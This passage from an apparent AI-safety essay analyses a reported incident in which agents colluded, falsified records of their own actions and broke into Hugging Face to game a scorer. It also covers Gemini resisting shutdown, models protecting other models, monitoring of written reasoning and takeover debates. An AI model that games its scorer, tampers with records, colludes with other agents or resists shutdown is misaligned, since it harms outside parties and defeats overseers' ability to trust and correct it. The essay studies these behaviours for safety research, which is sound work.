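Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but could produce useful information for the others, so not every agent acted as though it only wanted to pass its own task. Agents acting as recruiters pressured those that had little time left, or that had already seen the correct flag and so believed the scorer would fail them anyway. An agent that believes it has already failed loses nothing by helping, but it has no selfish reason to help either. An agent that volunteers for an experiment that may crash it also doesn't seem to have a survival drive.

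### Whether the motive changes the verdict

Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scorer. For anyone deciding whether the agents had done something dangerous, METR's finding about motive changes nothing. It matters much more to someone who has to predict what they would do next. (A motive, here, is the outcome that best explains what an agent does, whether or not the agent feels anything.)

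Each possible motive suggests a different experiment:

| Possible motive | Change to make | Expected result if this is the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the answers | Use tasks whose answers nobody has stored | Agents lose interest in outside data |
| Understanding the scorer | Tell the agents exactly how it works | Agents have no reason to investigate it |
| Helping other agents | Run each agent where it can't find others | Far fewer agents take part in attacks |
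| Habit from training | Make any of these changes | The behaviour largely continues |

METR could not run experiments like these on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not access it either. METR therefore had to infer the motive from records, whereas Google DeepMind's team could change what it had told Gemini and see whether the resistance disappeared.

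The agents may also have had several motives. An OpenAI researcher told METR that developers had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human protectiveness or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, and the conduct fits either explanation.

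We can't rely on modest goals to keep an agent within bounds. The agents in this incident only wanted to pass a test, an aim that nobody would have thought dangerous. Even with so little at stake, they took part in a large criminal-looking operation that involved breaking into another company. A limited aim does give an agent a reason to stop, as the organising agent perhaps did when Hugging Face turned out to be no use to it. An agent that wanted as much computing power as possible would have had no such reason.

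Thorstad's point about self-preservation applies here too. A means can help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences, so what the agent does depends on how much weight each goal has. The agents at Hugging Face apparently understood the relevant rule, but either it had too little weight or their understanding of it didn't affect what they chose.

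METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one we get. This is a personal view that the investigation couldn't test.

### What the written reasoning shows

Investigators could learn something about the agents' motives because these models write out their reasoning before they act. The agents wrote quite openly about cheating. At least 20% of those METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some of those records, though only in small tests as far as METR could tell. Yet the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read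 that too. In the cases METR saw, whenever agents gave a purpose for the tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

METR wasn't sure why the agents left their reasoning alone. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train models on it, so the agents had never learned to treat it as something a scorer might read. If this is right, the reasoning is useful evidence partly because developers have refrained from rewarding or punishing it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that if training penalises visible thoughts about cheating but still rewards successful cheating, the best-scoring strategy is to cheat without writing about it. The commenter thought developers might be able to reward clear writing safely in a separate training phase.

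Even when a model's reasoning is honest, someone has to read it. METR had three people and six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

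Readers on LessWrong also objected to the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, its agreement with METR limited the investigation to seven questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR replied that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in the places METR had marked. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. The limits on the investigation matter more for what happened before and after the attack than for the claim that hundreds of agents took part.

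The written reasons may not have caused the actions. A person can decide to join a group and then think of a respectable reason, and a model might do the same. The best evidence comes from cases where the reason changes and the action changes with it. The organising agent's loss of interest is an uncertain example. The shutdown experiments are more convincing because the team deliberately removed the conflict that Gemini had written about, and the resistance stopped. Researchers use the same logic when they edit a network's activations.

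### Consistent errors and random ones

A system can also do harm without having any stable aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, suppose each of three robots has an average squared error of 100 when it tries to stop at a door:

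| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 metres east of the door | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Scattered evenly around the door | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Scattered around a point 6 metres east | 36 | 64 | 64% |

The first robot behaves as if it had the wrong address. The second has the right address but can't stop where it means to.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But even among attempts at the same task, the longer ones were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate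 as the shorter ones.

The results for larger models were less simple. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that the networks learn the objective sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently over many steps.

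They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. One reason is that variance tends to build up over a long task unless something corrects it. Averaging several answers helps a great deal with exam questions, and in their tests the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. But an agent usually can't average over actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

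One weakness of error-incoherence as a guide to danger is that it measures variance as a share of total error, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance falls from 40 to 20, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

The measure also compares separate attempts, each of which may have a clear aim. If 100 agents chose 100 different wrong targets and each pursued its own skilfully, their results would be widely scattered. They would be rated incoherent, although each agent was a competent consequentialist during its own run. Violet Hour described such a case, an assistant with a different goal in each conversation. An evaluator has to worry about this kind of system because a single run can do serious harm.

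Attempts are also not always independent. Averaging works because random errors point in different directions, but the agents at Hugging Face read one another's messages. One agent's discovery became the whole group's target, and hundreds of agents switched to it within hours. In that situation, adding more agents makes the result more extreme instead of more moderate.

Hägele and colleagues qualify their conclusion because they believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, they worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve, which they see as a reason to study reward hacking and badly specified goals. ExploitGym had something close to such a mismatch, because it scored agents on tasks they could pass only by cheating. The break-in therefore doesn't refute their results, but it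 does show how important that qualification is. The models they tested were also considerably weaker than the agents OpenAI was running in 2026.

### Clean goals and shaped cognition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thought arguments for inevitable AI takeover treat a vague story about incentives as proof. He wrote that they also tacitly assume a model has a single narrow goal and pursues it "in a clean, consequentialist manner", whereas Anthropic's researchers had found models to be psychologically much more complex. He still took seriously the risk that AI systems will seek power, and defended what he called a more moderate version of the concern.

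A critic on LessWrong replied that Amodei had missed the point. The critic argued that power helps with most goals in economics, biology and computer security, and that this would be true even if nobody had ever built a language model. On this view, if current systems don't seek power, that is because they aren't yet very capable. Someone might build a powerful system that doesn't seek power, but someone else could then build a more powerful one that does.

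A defender of Amodei answered that having an incentive is different from acting on it. The defender contrasted two programming agents. One looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The other has what the defender called *shaped cognition*, meaning that training has shaped it to do the sort of thing that produces good code. It might find no fault in the argument for taking over the world, but it would go on writing code, as most people would.

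The defender thought that humans use both consequentialist reasoning and shaped cognition. Nobody reaches the Moon without reasoning about consequences, but experts in established fields mostly see the right move and make it, while novices try to work everything out. Language models seemed to rely mainly on shaped cognition, and perhaps developers could keep them that way. The defender added that this argument wasn't strong enough to justify building a very powerful AI. The critic was unimpressed by the example of experts, and said we should look at fiercely competitive settings where people can win or lose a huge amount.

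The critic and the defender were partly answering different questions. The critic described which systems would win a competition without limits, and the defender described what present training produces. An evaluator judging an existing agent needs an answer to the defender's question, though a company choosing what to build next year has reason to care about the critic's.

The agents at Hugging Face were hacking agents that stopped doing their assigned exercise, so they are a test of the defender's hope. Some of what they did may have been shaped cognition. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which makes the first step look like a habit. Later steps look more like means to an end, because the agents kept inventing ways to get past particular obstacles. Investigators couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in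 training, so we don't know how habit and means-end reasoning combined.

Cognition shaped by training is only as safe as the behavior that training reinforced. An agent repeatedly rewarded for getting past a scorer might attack the next scorer without comparing any outcomes. On the structural account, that agent isn't a consequentialist, but if it breaks into someone's computers, it does much the same harm as one that is.

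### Theorems, science and the expectations of 2021

In 2021, Ngo thought developers could train an AI to prove theorems far better than any human without it having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when discussing the ABC Conjecture. If proving theorems were enough to save the world, he would have made such a system the obvious research priority, but he didn't think the same approach would produce an AI that could solve the alignment problem.

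They disagreed more about science. Ngo argued that evolution had optimised human brains very little for science, so it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability at science than one with equal ability at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but expected the two abilities to be harder to separate than Ngo thought.

AI progress in mathematics has gone at least partly as Ngo hoped. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems through reinforcement learning, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six. These results fit Ngo's expectation but don't confirm it, because an olympiad can't show whether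 a system is far better than any human.

The plan account is nearly sufficient for judging a proof that a computer has checked. The theorem is true whatever the model was trying to do, and reading the proof can't put anyone's servers at risk. But we can learn little from the proof about whether the system lacks goals about the world, which is the other half of Ngo's claim. AlphaProof is close to what Ngo was imagining, because its developers trained it on theorems. A general model that is good at mathematics is a weaker test of his idea.

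The break-in is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The agents ran experiments, shared results and divided up problems, much as a research group would, and they used those abilities outside their assigned task, against the scorer and an outside company. But the assigned task was also hacking, so it called for similar skills. In Yudkowsky's analogy, they were like people who had learned to drive red cars and then drove a blue one. It would be more surprising and more informative if a model trained only on chemistry had done the same.

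We can't judge the goals of a different model that proves theorems by the attack, or excuse the hackers because of that model's proofs. An evaluator could learn more by giving the theorem-proving model the equivalent of an impossible ExploitGym task. They could ask it to prove a statement they know is false, in a sealed environment where it could tamper with its proof checker. They could then see whether it reports that the statement is false or tampers with the checker.
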